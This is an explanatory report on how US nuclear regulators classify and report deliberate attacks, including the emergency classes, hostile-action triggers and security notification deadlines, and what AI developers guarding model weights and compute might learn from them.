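# How safety-critical industries classify deliberate attacks, and what AI developers can take from it

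## Why an attack needs its own place in incident classification

An incident classification scheme sorts events at a facility into types and severity levels, each with a required response or report. Nuclear plants, airlines and power grids all have such schemes. Engineers and regulators designed most of them for accidents caused by things like worn parts, bad weather and operators' mistakes. Deliberate attacks fit these schemes poorly, and several industries have had to revise them or build new ones alongside them. Companies that develop advanced AI now face a similar problem, because people may try to steal their models or wreck the machines that run them.

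The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear facilities in the United States, uses "safety" to mean running a plant in a way that protects the public and the environment, and "security" to mean protecting the plant from adversaries who wish to do harm. A security event therefore differs from a safety event in that an adversary caused it or may have caused it. Much of the difficulty in classifying events comes from not knowing whether an adversary was involved.

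### What a scheme does with a failed pump

Late on 3 February 2026, staff at River Bend, a nuclear plant in Louisiana, were routinely testing a standby water pump when it faulted and shut off. The plant was running at full power. The fault tripped the breaker that fed one of the plant's electrical buses, the shared supply for a group of equipment. An emergency diesel generator started, as designed, and restored power to the bus. Because the breaker had tripped, operators also declared that a system for spraying water onto the reactor core was inoperable.

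The NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 13, 2026* (2026) shows that plant staff classified the event as both a genuine start of emergency power and a condition that could have kept a safety system from doing its job in an accident. Its severity was "Non Emergency". Both types must be reported within eight hours under *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The plant notified the NRC about six and a half hours after the failure. For the types of event listed in the eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system*, a written report must follow within 60 days of discovery. On 12 February the plant withdrew the safety-system part of its notification after determining that the core spray system had been operable all along, but the diesel start remained reportable.

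Classification turns an observation, such as a stopped pump, into a type, a level, a deadline and a duty to act or keep a record. For more serious events, the NRC has four emergency classes, in order of increasing severity: Unusual Event, Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency. It groups events by their actual or potential consequences and the response that follows, according to its *Emergency Classification* page. An Unusual Event brings operations staff to readiness, while a General Emergency starts predetermined measures to protect the public, so staff know from the class what to do. A plant enters a class when it meets an emergency action level, which the NRC describes as a pre-determined, site-specific, observable trigger. Because the plant sets these thresholds in advance, staff don't have to debate how serious an event is while it is happening.

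### What changes when a person is the cause

If someone had sabotaged the River Bend pump, the hardware would have behaved the same way. The accident rule alone would have led to the same two event types, the same "Non Emergency" class and the same eight-hour reporting deadline.

Plants carry spare equipment because independent failures seldom coincide. If each of two pumps fails independently once in a hundred demands, both fail together once in ten thousand. Accident analysts do allow for shared causes such as floods, but a saboteur who knows the plant can disable the first pump and then walk to the spare, so the one-in-ten-thousand figure no longer applies. Under the reporting rule in the eCFR, plants need not report a single component's failure as a threat to a safety function if redundant equipment in the same system was available to do the work. That is sensible for a worn bearing,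 but it also means that if a saboteur cuts the first pump's cable, the plant need not report it under that heading, even though a guard beside the second pump would be useful at that point.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC reviewed its emergency planning. In a bulletin to reactor licensees (the companies that hold the operating licences), it explained why security events needed different treatment (NRC, 2005). Accident classes are based on the state of the plant, meaning what has broken and what protection the design still provides. The revised classes also take account of the attackers, because the harm they might do is of "indeterminate magnitude". After one aircraft has hit a site, another may be on its way, and the control room instruments cannot show whether it is.

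The next target may also be a different plant. The rules at the time gave licensees up to an hour to call the NRC after discovering a security event. NRC staff wanted to cut that to about 15 minutes so that they could warn other licensees and federal agencies of a possible coordinated attack. A defective pump design may affect other plants too, but those plants can usually wait for the written report.

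The right response on site can also differ in an attack. An Alert normally triggers procedures for assembling and counting staff, but the bulletin cautioned that other measures, such as dispersal or sheltering, may suit an attack better, particularly one from the air. An attack also brings in the police, and agencies such as the FBI may be needed to help determine whether an aircraft crash was deliberate. The same emergency class can therefore call for different actions, which is a reason to mark an event as an attack rather than only raise its level.

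A scheme that covers attacks also has to settle who may read each report, which an accident scheme can mostly leave alone. The River Bend notice is public, and it names the pump, the breaker and the generator that took over. Engineers elsewhere can learn from those details. After an attack, the attacker could use the same kind of details to find out what the attack had achieved and which backup had limited it. US rules have a category for such sensitive material, called Safeguards Information. The eCFR's *§ 73.2 Definitions* section defines it to include unclassified details of security plans and of the location of vital equipment, if their disclosure could significantly raise the likelihood of sabotage or theft.

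The case for classifying attacks separately does not depend on attacks doing more damage than accidents. In the same bulletin, NRC staff held that a terrorist act would not cause a larger or faster release of radiation than the emergency plans already assumed. They still argued for earlier declarations, because the plant would need outside help and a warning would give more time to respond, though their view on releases could reasonably be grounds for leaving the classes unchanged. They also expected the condition of a plant after an attack to be very different from what crews usually practise in drills.

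### When the label describes only the damage

An incident description based on damage can be slow to indicate an attack, as a recent case at Amazon's data centres in the Gulf shows. On 1 March 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, something struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. AWS's status page labelled the incident a "localized power issue" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Amazon Data Center In UAE Hit By Unknown Objects*). AWS then wrote that "objects" had hit the building at around 4:30 a.m. Pacific time and started a fire. According to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, Amazon did not at first confirm an Iranian attack and referred the outlet to the status page.

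At 4:19 p.m. on 2 March, nearly 36 hours after the first impact, AWS posted that drone strikes had caused the damage. *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (w.media, 2026) reproduced the post. Drones had directly struck two facilities in the Emirates, and a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Two of the three "availability zones" in the Emirates region were badly impaired. AWS builds these zones as separate groups of data centres so that one can fail without the others, which means an accidental fire would seldom take out two.

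The early labels were all true, since there was a power problem and objects had hit the building. But they left out a lot. The operator of a neighbouring data centre who read "localized power issue" would have had no reason to prepare for a drone. This is no evidence that AWS kept anything from the authorities, who knew that missiles were falling, because a status page exists to tell customers which services work. Before it named the cause, AWS was already advising customers to recover from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe, so some of the right responses did not have to wait for attribution.

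Later that month, drone activity reportedly disrupted the AWS Bahrain region again. The status page listed no new event, only the 3 March update and services still marked "disrupted" (w.media, *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*, 2026). A record that tracks only service status can fail to show a second attack on a damaged site as a separate event.

### Zones on the ground, and what AI developers guard

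Nuclear sites have an advantage in recognising an attack early because they have boundaries. The outermost zone is the owner-controlled area. Inside it is the protected area, which has physical barriers and controlled entry, and inside that are the vital areas. These hold equipment whose failure or destruction could expose the public to radiation, along with the systems needed to protect the public afterwards. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, places the reactor, the control room, the used fuel pool and the main security alarm stations in the vital areas.

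The boundaries also help in deciding what to ignore. After a reporter drove onto the owner-controlled area of a plant, the NRC replied in *Clarification of Security Regulations for Nuclear Power Plants* (2014) that driving around a parking lot is not a breach of security. The public can enter parts of that area. An armed group crossing into the protected area would be a breach, and a guard can see it happen without knowing who they are or what they want.

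AI developers have buildings and fences too, but much of what they guard is data. They train and run models on compute clusters, which are sets of linked machines. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes billions of them. Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data, here the weights, out of the systems that hold them. Whoever copies the weights can run the model on other hardware, outside the developer's supervision. Speaking of models whose weights are public, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that a developer's safeguards are "effectively meaningless" in that situation. A thief with a copy would have the same freedom.

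A fire in a compute cluster resembles the failed pump because something stops working and people notice. Exfiltration can leave every machine running and the original weights in place. A smaller theft at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, shows how an attack can be hard to notice. According to SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026), attackers stole an access key in March 2026 and used about $600,000 of model credits over three weeks. The key had no spending limit, and METR's ordinary usage was so heavy that the theft did not stand out. Nothing had broken, so a scheme that covers only breakdowns would not have classified the theft as an incident.

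### Three design choices

An accident scheme can give attacks their own category or only a cause code, an extra field on an ordinary incident record. With a cause code, a sabotaged pump and a worn-out pump both count as pump failures, so the statistics stay together, and only one entry changes if investigators change their minds. But the code may be filled in too late. When River Bend notified the NRC, the cause of the pump fault was still under investigation, and in an attack the same field might stay blank through the hours that matter most. A separate category can have its own deadline, recipients and limits on disclosure from the start, but it forces an early decision about ambiguous events.

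Some rules combine the two arrangements. The NRC's *§ 76.120 Reporting requirements*, a rule for plants that enrich uranium, lists theft of nuclear material separately from a criticality event (an accidental nuclear chain reaction) but gives both the same one-hour reporting deadline. Similarly, each of the four emergency classes for reactors has separate descriptions of plant failures and security events. A General Emergency, for example, can mean either that the reactor core is severely damaged or that plant staff have lost physical control of the facility.

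A separate question is whether intent or observable facts should trigger the classification. Intent makes an event an attack, and US nuclear rules take it into account by excluding civil disobedience from their definition of "hostile action". But intent is usually the last thing anyone establishes. If a large aircraft hit a plant, the NRC expected federal agencies to help determine whether it was an accident, but said the plant should not unduly delay its declaration while waiting for them. Similarly, the eCFR defines "time of discovery" as the moment when a person with suitable training or experience observes, identifies or learns of a security-significant event, and does not require that person to know the motive.

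Observable triggers will produce false alarms. How much that matters depends largely on how easily a report can be withdrawn. River Bend withdrew its report nine days later with a few sentences. False alarms are a bigger problem where the first report sends armed police to a site or becomes public before anyone can correct it.

The remaining question is whether attempted attacks should count as incidents. Accident schemes already cover more than actual harm. For example, one of River Bend's two entries concerned something that *could have* prevented a safety function. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) compares US incident regimes in nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences and finds that they set clear criteria in advance and count near misses or early signs of harm as incidents. Its own proposal concerns dangers from AI systems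 already in public use, not attacks on developers, but the comparison shows that counting near misses would not be unusual. The uranium rule goes further than most, since its one-hour deadline applies even when someone only believes that a person has attempted a theft.

METR had a case of this kind in May 2026, when, SC Media reported, attackers kept up a campaign against its public systems to try to reach frontier models. They used automated searches for vulnerabilities and credential stuffing (trying stolen login details in bulk). METR also found that it had accidentally left a route open to unpublished evaluation data, but saw no evidence that the attackers had used it or reached non-public data. A scale based on damage would rate the campaign close to zero, but another developer with similar models would still want to hear about it that week. However, strangers probe public servers every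 day, and a duty to report each probe would overwhelm the regulator. A rule that counts attempts therefore needs a minimum threshold, such as how long a campaign lasts or how far inside the attackers get.

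## US nuclear emergency classes after September 2001

The four US emergency classes covered attacks long before 2001. In November 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published NUREG-0654, guidance on emergency plans that gave examples of events for each class. The examples included a security threat, attempted entry or attempted sabotage for an Unusual Event; an ongoing security compromise for an Alert; an imminent loss of physical control of the plant for a Site Area Emergency; and an actual loss of physical control for a General Emergency.

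The planning around these entries still assumed an accident. Reyes (2005), then the NRC's executive director for operations, described that assumption to its commissioners in *Recommended Enhancements of Emergency Preparedness and Response at Nuclear Power Plants*. Planners expected a broken component or an operator's mistake to start an emergency, and further failures to raise it one class at a time. An attack might not develop in such a logical order, and staff might find it harder to diagnose. Reyes wanted plants to declare an emergency earlier in an attack than they would in an accident.

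### The orders of February 2002

The NRC had already taken a first step in that direction on 25 February 2002, when it issued orders to the licensees of all 104 US commercial power reactors. According to the NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011), the notice of a later rule, the orders required each plant to adopt emergency action levels (EALs) for a credible threat and to declare at least an Unusual Event when it received one. Plants also had to check that they had enough people to carry out their security and emergency plans at the same time, and that emergency staff could gather somewhere else if an attack closed the usual rooms.

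Security plans and emergency plans can interfere with each other. Before the orders, some plants relied on guards to carry out parts of the emergency plan, although in an attack the guards would probably be busy defending the site. At another plant, concrete security barriers blocked a road needed for evacuation under the emergency plan.

The orders dealt with the threat of an attack, but NRC staff still had to work out how the higher classes should apply during an actual attack. An advisory to licensees about air attacks included limited guidance on EALs but did little to resolve this. Most licensees responded by referring to their existing emergency plans, according to the NRC's *Additional Emergency Preparedness Information*, a status report to the commissioners. Staff thought the licensees had lacked the information that the agency then supplied in Bulletin 2005-02 on 18 July 2005.

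### A voluntary change with answers under oath

The NRC used its power to demand information from licensees, and the bulletin required each of them to answer in writing, under oath, within 30 days. A company that could not meet the deadline had 15 days to propose an alternative and justify it. The bulletin did not require any plant to change its emergency plan, and the NRC did not class it as a "backfit", its term for a new requirement placed on a plant that already has its licence.

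The questions covered five areas: the emergency classes and their EALs, notifying the NRC (which its staff wanted done within about 15 minutes), protecting people on site, calling in emergency staff, and drills. For each area, the licensee had to state whether it already had the provisions in the bulletin and, if not, whether it planned to adopt them and by what date. A licensee could keep its own approach, but it had to describe the differences and explain why its approach was adequate.

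NRC staff also did most of the drafting. Plants used one of three EAL schemes: the 1980 examples in NUREG-0654, an industry scheme called NUMARC/NESP-007, or NEI 99-01 from the Nuclear Energy Institute. The bulletin supplied wording for each scheme and listed older entries to delete. A plant could change its emergency plan without prior approval only if the change did not make the plan less effective. Staff wrote that adopting the supplied wording unchanged would "probably" not make a plan less effective, so a plant could use it without waiting for a licensing review.

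Plants had also needed the agreement of state and local authorities to change their EALs. A recent rule change had removed that requirement and kept only an annual review with those authorities, according to the NRC's *Background Information in Support of Staff Recommendations*. This made adoption faster, but it also gave the people who would respond to an Alert less say over what counted as one.

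All 64 licensees agreed to adopt the new EALs, 63 of them within 180 days and the other within 210 because of an outage. This was a much better result than the earlier advisory achieved with the same companies. The bulletin introduced the ready-made text and the sworn answers at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

### What counts as a hostile action

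The new EALs depend on the definition of "hostile action", which is an act against a nuclear plant or its staff that uses violent force to destroy equipment, take hostages or intimidate the licensee to achieve an end. This includes attacks by air, land or water using guns, explosives, projectiles, vehicles or other devices that deliver destructive force. Other acts that satisfy the definition's "overall intent" may also count.

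The definition excludes civil disobedience and felonies that are not part of a concerted attack on the plant. NRC staff gave the examples of hunters on the plant's land and a physical dispute between employees. Such events can still lead to an emergency declaration under other EALs. In the NEI 99-01 version, for instance, plant staff should consider strikes and civil disturbances when deciding whether a security event amounts to an Unusual Event.

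The definition centres on violent force, so it fits some kinds of sabotage badly. An employee who secretly closes a valve to wreck the reactor has used no violence, although the phrase about overall intent might cover that case. If it does not, the plant could still classify the event under the older entry for attempted sabotage, or under a general EAL for security events listed in its Safeguards Contingency Plan. That plan is confidential, so part of the classification scheme is not public.

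Control room staff declare the emergency, but they can rely on the site security force to identify an attack. The main hostile-action EALs take effect when the security force reports that an attack is occurring or has occurred. For the security events in the confidential plan, NEI 99-01 likewise relies on the security shift supervisors, because they are trained to confirm them. The operators then need to know only what the guards have reported and where the event is happening.

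### The four classes with attacks written in

The bulletin added a security clause to the description of each class. The table shows shortened versions of these clauses beside the accident descriptions and the main new triggers.

| Class | Accident description | Security clause | Main attack triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Potential degradation of plant safety | A security threat to the protection of the facility | A credible threat to the specific site; an aircraft threat more than 30 minutes away |
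| Alert | Actual or potential substantial degradation of plant safety | Probable life-threatening risk to staff, or damage to equipment, from a hostile act | An airliner threat less than 30 minutes away; hostile action in the owner-controlled area |
| Site Area Emergency | Actual or likely major failure of functions that protect the public | Malicious acts that could lead to the likely failure of equipment needed to protect the public, or that block access to it | Hostile action in the protected area |
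| General Emergency | Actual or imminent substantial core damage, with possible loss of containment | Actual loss of physical control of the facility | A hostile force controls equipment, so that staff cannot operate what they need to maintain safety functions |

Under the previous version of NEI 99-01, a hostile force had to enter the protected area before the plant declared an Alert, and a vital area before it declared a Site Area Emergency. The bulletin replaced both triggers with ones set one zone further out, so plants would declare each class earlier in an attack. An attack in the owner-controlled area became an Alert, and one in the protected area became a Site Area Emergency. Plants that used NUMARC/NESP-007 had treated a bomb found inside the protected area but outside the vital areas as an Unusual Event. The bulletin deleted that entry and put such cases under the new Alert for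 hostile action.

To trigger a General Emergency through "loss of physical control of the facility", attackers must hold equipment that the plant needs to shut down the reactor, keep water on the core or remove its heat. The trigger is not met if staff can control that equipment from another location, so losing the control room alone may not be enough. Staff must also consider spent fuel pool cooling if attackers control it and fuel damage is imminent.

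### Why the triggers come before the damage

An accident EAL usually describes something that has gone wrong at the plant. Several attack EALs describe a warning, so a plant can meet them while every system is working normally. NRC staff called declarations based on such warnings "anticipatory". The potential for a radiation release is not the only reason given for the airliner Alert. The plant would also need outside help, and some ways of protecting staff only work before the impact.

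Staff did not expect an attack to make a release larger or faster, but Reyes pointed out that the events leading to core damage might come at a different pace or in a different order. A plant that waited for its instruments to show degraded safety could lose the time it needed to call for help and move people to safety.

Early declarations also depend on advance warning. NRC staff argued that federal agencies had become better at sharing and assessing information. When the threat is an aircraft, the air defence command NORAD provides the plane's status and the NRC passes it to the plant.

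The drawback is that a plant will sometimes declare an emergency and nothing will happen. The bulletin limits this by requiring that a threat be credible, which staff judge with the help of the confidential contingency plan, and that a warning about an aircraft be a validated notification from the NRC. It also requires only the plant under threat to declare an emergency, even if the NRC warns others.

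### An aircraft attack, step by step

If the NRC tells a plant that a hijacked airliner is heading towards it and 45 minutes away, the plant declares an Unusual Event, even if the reactor is running normally and no one is hurt. The declaration puts staff and outside responders on notice.

Fifteen minutes later the airliner is still approaching. Once it is less than 30 minutes away, the plant declares an Alert. At 800 kilometres per hour, the aircraft could still be almost 400 kilometres from the site. The Alert gives outside responders a reason to activate, and the shift supervisor has to decide how to protect the people at the plant. The options in the bulletin include evacuating likely target buildings, dispersing the licensed operators so that one impact does not kill them all, and opening the security gates to let people leave while guards continue to defend them. If there is too little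 time, people can shelter in buildings away from the likely targets. The usual head count can wait until after the attack.

The Unusual Event refers to an "aircraft" threat, but the Alert refers to an "airliner", and each plant's procedure defines how large an airliner is. A small private plane inside the 30-minute limit might therefore not meet the Alert trigger for an airborne threat.

If the airliner crashes in the protected area, the plant declares a Site Area Emergency, even if the plane hits nothing important. A crash in the owner-controlled area would leave the plant at an Alert. The class is higher in the protected area because attackers there could soon threaten vital equipment, so outside responders should begin preparing measures to protect the public.

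The crash alone does not meet the hostile-action trigger for a General Emergency, because an aircraft cannot take control of equipment. The plant would declare a General Emergency if an armed group entered the site during the fire and seized the pumps and controls that cool the core, and staff could not operate them from anywhere else. The crash could also lead to a General Emergency without an armed group if it damaged the reactor enough, so NRC staff advised plants to consider declaring one based on their actual condition after an impact.

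In a real attack, a plant could skip some of these steps. If the first warning comes when the aircraft is ten minutes away, the plant starts with an Alert. If there is no warning, it may start with a Site Area Emergency.

### Objections from the states

When a nuclear plant declares an emergency, many people outside the plant have work to do. The emergency management agencies of Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Vermont raised concerns about the bulletin in *Impact of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Emergency Preparedness Security Enhancements to Offsite Planning*. They agreed that emergency plans needed review after 2001 but objected to changing the meaning of the classes without changing the plans that relied on them.

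State and local plans assumed that a higher class meant a greater risk of a radiation release. An Alert for an approaching airliner did not fit that assumption. It might call for a very different response from an ordinary Alert, and several plants might need help at the same time. The state would also have to deal with a crashed airliner wherever it came down. Police and homeland security officials would need to take part from the Unusual Event onwards, but the existing radiological plans and training did not formally include them.

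The agencies also expected many security events to end quickly. By the time guards had dealt with an intruder, state and local responders might already have mobilised for an Alert or a Site Area Emergency. NRC staff saw this early mobilisation as a benefit because help takes time to arrive. Which of them is right depends on how often credible threats come to nothing and how much harm each unnecessary mobilisation does, including by tying up responders who may be needed elsewhere.

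The states also complained about the process, saying that FEMA and its parent department had given them no guidance and that they could not change their own plans without federal approval. They wanted to work through each scenario in the bulletin with the NRC, FEMA and the plant operators, but felt they were instead catching up with "well-meaning but ill-conceived regulation".

The NRC kept attacks inside the four classes but made some concessions on consultation. Even before the bulletin, staff had held back two proposals that would have directly affected outside responders. One was to recommend sheltering or limited evacuation of the public before a General Emergency, and the other was to shorten the first notification to state and local authorities. Staff said both needed more discussion with those authorities and FEMA. At a public meeting in August and September 2005, state, local and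 tribal governments asked for flexibility rather than a single approach for every site.

Later reviews supported one of the states' main worries, that the same local police might have to help defend a plant and direct evacuation traffic during an attack. In 2011, the NRC reported that a federal review of every nuclear site had often found gaps in the planning for such resources. The agency responded by requiring plants to name the state, local and federal organisations they would depend on during a hostile action, and the help they expected from each. This makes plants consider whether their emergency and security plans rely on the same police officers, although it does not increase the number available.

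### From industry guidance to a binding rule

While this discussion continued, the Nuclear Energy Institute wrote guidance on implementing the bulletin. It revised the guidance in November 2005 and asked the NRC to endorse it. The NRC's *Proposed Generic Communication; Endorsement of Nuclear Energy Institute Guidance* (2006) described the guidance as one acceptable method and allowed licensees to use others. The draft told licensees using the guidance to coordinate changes to their plans with outside responders. The NRC issued the final endorsement on 19 July 2006.

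By then the industry had agreed to the new EALs, but the NRC decided not to rely on a voluntary agreement. Existing licensees could later drop the changes in the bulletin, and companies behind new plants would not have been party to the agreement. The agency also worried that plants would apply voluntary guidance differently, leaving outside responders with different triggers at different sites.

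In May 2009 the NRC published a proposed rule. The agency received 94 submissions containing 687 comments, and held 11 public meetings with FEMA. The commissioners approved the final version on 30 August 2011, according to the NRC's page on the rulemaking. The agency published it on 23 November, and it took effect on 23 December 2011, almost ten years after the first orders.

The rule requires power reactor licensees to have EALs for hostile action. They must also identify alternative facilities for emergency staff and protect people on site during an attack, so that enough staff survive to shut down the reactor and carry out the emergency plan. The NRC held that its other security orders and rules already ensured adequate protection, and it justified the new requirements as a substantial improvement. It decided not to extend the EAL requirement to research and test reactors without further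 analysis.

Clear triggers do not guarantee that staff will use them in time. Between 2000 and 2009, the NRC found 13 real events, of any cause, in which a plant had declared an emergency too late or not at all. Staff can also lose the means of observing a trigger, because some plants modified an instrument without updating the EAL that relied on it. One plant's new earthquake sensors, for instance, no longer gave the direct reading that staff needed to classify an earthquake.

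### Drills that include an attack

The 2011 rule also required plants to include hostile-action scenarios in their drills and exercises. Plants already held exercises every two years, but these had become predictable. The emergency always moved up through the classes in order. Staff could never fix the problem before radiation escaped, the release came after the plant declared a General Emergency, and it ended before the exercise did. NRC staff worried that people who had practised this sequence many times would come to expect it.

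In the attack exercise that the NRC described in 2005, the normal shift starts in the plant's simulator and learns of the attack through messages and telephone calls. The shift has to notify the NRC, declare the right emergency classes and protect people on site while the attack continues. After one to three hours, the exercise pauses and jumps ahead. Emergency staff then return to a plant with fires, casualties, broken instruments and areas that guards have not yet secured. They have another three or four hours to work out what is damaged and how to keep the core cool.

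The exercise mainly tests the emergency response, so it does not show attackers defeating the guards. Its designers must also avoid revealing which combination of equipment an attacker would need to destroy, so they simulate more damage than any one such combination would involve. Licensees also keep the detailed scenarios out of public view.

Plants tried out attack drills in a voluntary three-year programme that ended in December 2009. The drills exposed coordination problems, partly because public agencies used a standard national system for managing incidents and plant operators did not have to. The NRC considered requiring plants to use the system but decided against it. Early in an attack, a local police officer, whose authority does not come from the NRC, would probably be in charge. A federal rule for the plant could therefore still conflict with local responders' arrangements.

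### Proposed changes in 2026

The 2011 changes appear to have remained in place into the second half of 2026. A copy of the emergency planning regulations on the website CustomsMobile, last checked for updates on 26 August, still contained the 2011 rule's provisions for plants that were applying for licences at the time. By then, the NRC was reconsidering many of the surrounding requirements, following an executive order to reform the agency. In June, its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed revising the agency's security rules and its drug and alcohol testing programmes.

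A larger package followed on 1 July (NRC, 2026). It would let all types of reactor use "performance-based" emergency planning and allow emergency planning zones that depend on each plant's design. Performance-based rules set the result a plant must achieve and leave it more freedom over the method. The announcement does not mention hostile-action EALs. If the final rule gave plants an alternative to the existing requirements, its details would determine whether those plants still needed the same EALs.

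The NRC has also approved a cut of about 50 percent in the resources for security inspections at plants, according to a law firm's account, Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The revisions cover force-on-force exercises, in which mock attackers test a plant's defences. NRC staff drew on what they saw in those exercises when they wrote the 2005 bulletin and the 2011 rule. The cut does not change the emergency classes, but it could make it harder for the agency to find out how well plants would apply them in an attack.

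## The US nuclear rule on security notifications and logs

Most security problems at a nuclear plant, such as a missed guard patrol, a failed fence sensor, or a stranger photographing the gate, never lead to an emergency declaration. Separate NRC rules determine which of these events a plant must report by telephone, how quickly, and which it need only log. Until 2023 the main rule was section 73.71 of Title 10 of the federal regulations (10 CFR 73.71). Sections 73.1200 to 73.1215 have since replaced it.

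### The one-hour rule

In 1981, plants had to telephone the NRC within one hour about some security events and within 24 hours about others. A 1987 revision lengthened the list of one-hour events and replaced the 24-hour call with a written entry in the plant's own "safeguards event log", which inspectors could read when they visited. The rule then stayed essentially the same until 2023, according to the NRC's guide for licensees, *Physical Security Event Notifications, Reports, and Records* (2023).

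This left plants with one hour to report any security event that required a call, whether it was an armed attack or an attempt to bring a banned item through the gate. An hour was too long for an armed attack and shorter than necessary for many of the other events.

An hour is too long to wait during an attack because the NRC has to warn other possible targets, including other nuclear plants, military bases and critical infrastructure. If attackers strike two plants 40 minutes apart and the first plant calls within 15 minutes, the NRC has at least 25 minutes to warn the second. If the first plant takes the full hour, the warning comes 20 minutes after the second attack has begun.

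### Eighteen years from request to rule

The 15-minute request in Bulletin 2005-02 did not become a binding rule until 14 March 2023. Much of the delay came from the NRC's decision to combine it with new rules on guards' weapons.

Three weeks after the bulletin, Congress gave the NRC the power to let plant guards use machine guns and certain other weapons despite state laws and some federal ones. The agency could not use this power until it published guidelines approved by the Attorney General. In October 2006 it proposed a large package of reactor security rules that covered the weapons and the reporting of security events. The guidelines were still not ready when the NRC completed the package in March 2009, so it left the weapons rules out. It also held back the reporting rules because it wanted to add a requirement to report stolen or lost weapons to local police.

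The guidelines came out in September 2009, and the NRC published a new proposal in February 2011. It then issued two supplementary proposals on weapons, in 2013 and 2015. The guidelines changed again in March 2019, and the agency held its last public meeting on the rule that May. The history in the final rule, the NRC's *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023), does not explain the nearly four years that followed.

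NEI, the industry's trade association, had asked the NRC to proceed with the reporting rules and the weapons rules separately. The NRC (2022) refused in its published replies to comments, saying it was more efficient to make related changes together. It did separate out the reporting of cyberattacks, after its staff requested this in December 2013, and issued a final rule on it in November 2015, more than seven years before the rest. Cyberattack reporting was a narrower subject, but its earlier completion suggests that plants could have had a binding 15-minute rule much sooner if the NRC had not tied it to the weapons rules.

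Plants could follow the voluntary guidance in the meantime, so the delay did not necessarily slow warnings of attacks. Voluntary reporting worked less well for suspicious activity, where the NRC found that licensees had been inconsistent in what they reported and how quickly.

The final rule took effect on 13 April 2023, and licensees had until 8 January 2024 to comply. The NRC estimated that the whole rule, including the weapons provisions, would cost industry and the agency about $3 million. NRC staff withdrew an older handbook on security reports and planned to wait until after the compliance period to hold a question-and-answer workshop and then revise the handbook. Plants therefore had to write their new procedures before they could ask questions at the workshop.

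The NRC's amendments of 30 March 2026 extended the reporting duties in these sections to plants licensed under Part 53, a newer framework designed with advanced reactors in mind. The amended text also refers to section 73.100, which contains security requirements for those plants. The deadlines did not change.

### The deadlines

The table summarises the duties for fixed sites, based on the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of physical security events* (2023) and the three sections that follow it. Shipments of nuclear material have a parallel set of deadlines.

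| Duty | Deadline | Typical triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Call to the NRC (73.1200) | 15 minutes | The plant starts a security response to an actual or imminent hostile action; officials warn of an attack expected within 12 hours |
| Call to the NRC (73.1200) | 1 hour | Reason to believe that someone has committed, attempted or threatened theft of nuclear material or significant damage to a reactor; tampering that interrupts a reactor's normal operation; an official warning of an attack more than 12 hours away |
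| Call to the NRC (73.1200) | 4 hours | An unauthorised person enters or tries to enter a protected or vital area; someone brings in or tries to bring in contraband; a guard's weapon goes missing inside those areas |
| Call to the NRC (73.1200) | 8 hours | A security system fails and the plant does not put a compensatory measure in place in time; tampering that does not interrupt a reactor's normal operation |
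| Suspicious activity report (73.1215) | 4 hours | Surveillance of the site; attempts to get non-public security information from staff; challenges to security systems |
| Log entry (73.1210) | 24 hours | A security system fails but the plant compensates in time; other lapses that weaken security |
| Written report (73.1205) | 60 days after the call | Most events that the plant reported by telephone |

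These periods generally run from the time of discovery, except the one for the written report. If an event fits more than one description, the shortest deadline applies. A plant can meet several duties in one call if the caller identifies each regulation involved.

In the 15-minute call, the caller need only name the site, the type of event (such as an armed assault or a vehicle bomb) and whether it is imminent, in progress or neutralised. The plant may ask the police for help and start the armed response first, even if this makes the call late. After the call, the NRC can ask the plant to keep a knowledgeable person on an open telephone line. The plant does not have to call if the NRC gave the warning that led to the response.

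NRC staff listed examples of events that require a call within 15 minutes. They include gunfire from outside that hits the plant and endangers people there, an explosion close to the site, and a vehicle that rams the security barrier. An event away from the site can also count, such as the kidnapping of employees' relatives to force the employees to break the law. The guide's definition of hostile action is somewhat broader than the one in the 2005 bulletin because it expressly includes using force to steal nuclear material.

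The requirement to call within 15 minutes applies to power reactors, spent fuel storage facilities and sites licensed to hold the largest quantities of weapons-usable material. The shortest deadline for research reactors is one hour.

### How the same act can have different deadlines

The deadline for reporting an intrusion depends partly on whether the intruder used force. If someone enters the protected area unnoticed, the plant must report it within four hours of discovering the entry. If an unauthorised person or vehicle breaks in violently, the plant should, under the guide, report it within 15 minutes. The four-hour deadline also applies to attempted entries, so staff don't have to establish how far the intruder got to know the deadline.

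A plant must report tampering within one hour if it interrupts the reactor's normal operation. If it doesn't, the plant has eight hours, or four if the tampering could prevent guards from carrying out their plan to protect a "target set", a group of equipment whose combined loss could lead to a release of radiation.

These deadlines help when a saboteur disables one pump while its spare still works, a case the safety rules can miss. The plant must report the tampering within eight hours at the latest, and within one hour if it has reason to believe that someone has significantly damaged the reactor. Staff still have to notice signs of tampering, since a pump that appears to have worn out would not trigger either deadline.

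### What the industry asked for

NEI objected to the 15-minute deadline. It argued that staff could not assess an attack correctly and gather the required information in that time, and that the call could interfere with the response. It asked the NRC to remove the requirement or return to the bulletin's wording, "approximately 15 minutes". The NRC kept the fixed limit because other sites needed the warning. But it dropped a proposed requirement that callers give a spoken authentication code, after another commenter called it complex and burdensome.

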